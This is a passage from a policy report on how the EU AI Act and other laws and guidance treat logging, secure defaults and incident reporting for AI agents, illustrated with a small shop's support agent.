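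The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a purpose listed as high-risk. A company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs and another rank the summaries. Adding a human approver wouldn't change a system's high-risk classification. A developer can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

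It is harder to tell whether general-purpose agents are high-risk. The European Commission proposes that a product count as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. Many office agents could therefore count as high-risk even though their developers have never thought of them as recruitment software. But the guidelines are a draft, which was open for consultation until June 23, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

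A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. Suppose the shop opens a branch in Ireland, and Marta has the support agent rank applicants for a job there. The shop could then take on the duties of a "provider", which is roughly the Act's term for a developer. The software company would have to supply documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access. If the company had clearly specified that customers must not change the agent into a high-risk system, it would owe none of this, and the shop could have a developer's duties without the company's help.

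### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. Amendments signed on July 8, 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The full text of the amendments is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database.

A system already on the market or in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. A deployer could start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the required logs if its design never changed significantly. The exemption may not last long for most agents, because developers keep replacing their models and tools. For systems meant for public authorities, it ends on August 2, 2030 at the latest.

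One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Developers therefore still have no harmonised standard for what an adequate log contains.

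### Whether "events" means every tool call

The official text of *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the developer's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

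The text doesn't mention tool calls and is unlikely to require a record of every one. It ties the events to those purposes and requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The lawmakers also wrote a detailed list for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, likewise concludes that the law doesn't specify what data to record and that the developer should decide from the risk assessment and the intended purpose.

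But a log that showed only when an agent started and stopped would serve none of the three purposes. For a recruitment agent, the test might come out like this:

| Event | Does monitoring need it? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads an applicant's CV | Yes, to see what information it had |
| The agent stores a score or sends a rejection | Yes, because this affects the applicant |
| The agent looks up the date of a public holiday | Probably not |
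| The developer replaces the model | Yes, although no tool call takes place |

Logging every call may be neither necessary to satisfy Article 12, as the holiday lookup shows, nor sufficient, as the new model shows.

Even if Article 12 doesn't strictly require a per-action log, a careful developer will probably record all tool calls, because deciding in advance which reads are harmless is likely to take more work than storing short entries. For many agents, a per-action log is therefore the easiest way to comply.

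Article 12 omits two requirements that matter for attribution. Outside biometric identification, it doesn't expressly require the log to identify any person, so four employees could share one chat window with a recruitment agent, as employees did with the shop's support agent, without clearly breaking this rule. It also doesn't require tamper-evident storage.

### Who has to keep the logs

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Anthropic's Compliance API offers only 30 days of history for some Claude Cowork sessions, which would be too short for a high-risk use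 unless the deployer exported the records in time.

Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the model's supplier holds part of the record, it may be that neither the developer nor the deployer has to keep that part. The amended Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. A sensible developer would use that agreement to get the missing logs, though this requirement doesn't mention logs.

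The wording also leaves some doubt about products that ship with logging off. Article 12 requires the system to allow automatic recording, and Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it generates. A developer could argue that a setting to turn logging on is enough, and a deployer who never found the setting would have no logs to keep. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system, so clear instructions to turn logging on would remove most of the doubt, though a rule requiring products to ship with logging on would remove more.

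### Reporting incidents

Several laws require organisations to report serious incidents or submit to audits, which is difficult without records:

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
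| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year | 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

A notice from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the EU dates. A deployer there must tell the developer immediately, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

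The three American laws are aimed at companies that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't bind the shop, and they probably don't bind the software company that sold it the agent. They also cover only serious incidents. SB 53 covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, so a £640 refund for a kettle wouldn't count.

None of these laws requires a per-action log. A developer will need some record of an incident to describe it within 72 hours, and an auditor will want evidence that the company followed its own safety rules, but the company can largely decide what form these records take. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that logs little may discover, and so report, fewer incidents. Unless the law also requires companies to keep records, this gives them a reason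 to log less.

The 2026 amendments let the European Commission's AI Office order an operator to retain data and documents if the same company develops both the agent and its underlying model, with some exceptions. Such an order would prevent a company from deleting its logs during an investigation, but it can't recover tool calls that nobody recorded.

For the shop, ordinary data protection law matters more than any of this. The shop committed a personal data breach when it emailed one customer's address and order history to another. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. Where possible, it must say roughly how many people and records are involved. The law doesn't require Marta to log tool calls, but her customer-records server kept no logs, so she knows of one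 affected person and can't give a reliable total.

### What official guidance recommends

The most specific government advice on agents' logs comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, announced it on May 1. TechInformed reports that the guidance advises operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning and decisions. They should also log changes to identities and privileges, and keep human-readable logs of tool use. This is close to a per-action log and much more than Article 12 requires. The guidance also advises organisations to consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For the nightly returns, the shop's ordinary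 script may well be the better choice.

The NCSC recommends small pilot projects, secure default configurations and temporary credentials that an organisation can revoke when the task ends, according to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*. The shop's permanent payment key and Marta's mailbox login would both go against that advice.

In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is at an earlier stage. In a draft paper on agent identity, it states that the benefits of agents "cannot be realized without the ability to understand how identity principles" apply to them, and it asks industry how this should work. Companies can learn from the questions, but the paper does not yet set any requirements.

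The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, is more useful on who should do what. Its companion report on agents divides the work like this:

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Limit permissions to the current task | Decide which actions need fresh approval, and avoid broad access to the machine |
| Identity | Build the system that issues credentials and shows who authorised the agent | Set identity rules, and manage credentials when agents or models change |
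| Logging | Record inputs, tool calls, arguments, results and reasoning | Adapt logging to the agent's work, protect the logs and respond to alerts |

The advice to developers is to "build logging architecture that captures inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces". Deployers should "configure logging to the agent's operational context". If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent. Cloud companies should tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

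This division is sensible because only the software company can make the harness record what the model proposed, and only the shop knows that refunds over £200 need approval. But the deployer can't configure approval logging if the developer hasn't built it, and even a good logging system is wasted if the deployer never sets up storage.

Article 12 expressly requires only that logs be automatic. The Singapore report is less convincing when it describes regulators as converging on logs that are also tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, because that convergence is mostly in voluntary guidance.

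Inventories get less attention than logs or identity. None of the Singapore report's ten principles covers keeping a list of agents, though the Australian guidance recommends a trusted registry. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, and public authorities must not use a system that should be registered there but isn't. These registers would help a buyer check a product, but Marta couldn't use them to find out whether the web team's test agent was still running.

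### Whether secure defaults and logs should be compulsory

There are good reasons not to leave passwords and logging entirely to the market. The people harmed by a badly secured agent often had no say in how it was set up. The shop's customers couldn't choose whether the records server required a password, and they can't inspect its logs. Even deployers have trouble choosing well, because many developers don't disclose what their agents record. Deployers also have a reason not to keep good logs, since logs cost money and may later be used against them, and a deployer without any can say it found no sign of harm.

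Logging also has to start before anyone needs the logs. A regulator can order a company to fix a weak password after an attack, but the company can't then produce records it never kept. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

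#### Cost to small and open-source developers

A student who publishes a free MCP server can't afford lawyers and audits or spend years on paperwork, and might stop publishing. The EU has partly accepted this objection. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies use simplified technical documentation, and they require quality management to be proportionate to a developer's size. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need the written agreement that other suppliers must sign. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems, included in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't cover high-risk systems.

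Cost is a good argument against making everyone pay for audits, but a weak one against secure defaults. Generating a key at installation takes only a little code, and short log entries cost a small deployer almost nothing to store.

A law that exempts all individual developers would leave many servers open, because most of the servers in which Padilla reported flaws belonged to such developers. It would be better to put the duty on companies that offer popular frameworks and hosting platforms commercially. If their products required a login for outside connections by default, thousands of small developers would be covered without needing to know the law.

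#### Privacy

A law requiring every employer to store all of its employees' typed requests for six months would create a large surveillance archive and an attractive target for thieves. Article 26 sets a minimum period for keeping logs but no maximum, though data protection law takes precedence over it on how long to keep them.

A better rule would require short log entries, similar to the shop's, and make storing the text of conversations optional, with a short limit on how long it could be kept. Each entry would still have to identify a person, at least by a code. That drawback seems acceptable for an agent that can spend money or read customer records, but probably not for one that only searches public documentation, which a mandate should exempt.

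#### Compliance on paper

A company can comply with a logging law and still be unable to explain a particular action its AI system took. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. American federal agencies must by law keep inventories of their AI systems, but auditors still found systems missing from them.

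This is probably the most serious objection to compulsory logs, and more paperwork won't resolve it. An inspector could use the shop's rehearsal, picking one payment from the bank's records and giving the company a day to trace it, which a policy document wouldn't help it do. Inspectors can't visit every deployer, but they could test a few and publish the results.

The objection is much weaker against a rule requiring secure defaults. Anybody can install a product, connect from another machine and see whether it requires a credential. So lawmakers who doubt they can enforce a logging rule could still start with one on defaults.

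#### Rules that age quickly

Existing laws against factory passwords do not cover most agents, and the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules changed several times within two years. A law that named today's protocols or log formats would soon be out of date.

The usual approach is to set the goal in law and leave the details to technical standards, as the EU has tried to do. The word "events" in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is general enough to cover agents. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year, and under certain conditions it can add new ones without a new act of parliament. But the broad wording left developers dependent on standards, and when those came late, lawmakers postponed the duties by a year or more.

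Legislators could avoid some of that delay by writing a simple minimum into the law and leaving only the formats to standards bodies. The law could require that networked agent software not give strangers access by default, and that any agent able to move money or read personal data record who requested each such action and what happened. Neither rule depends on MCP, OAuth or any particular kind of model.
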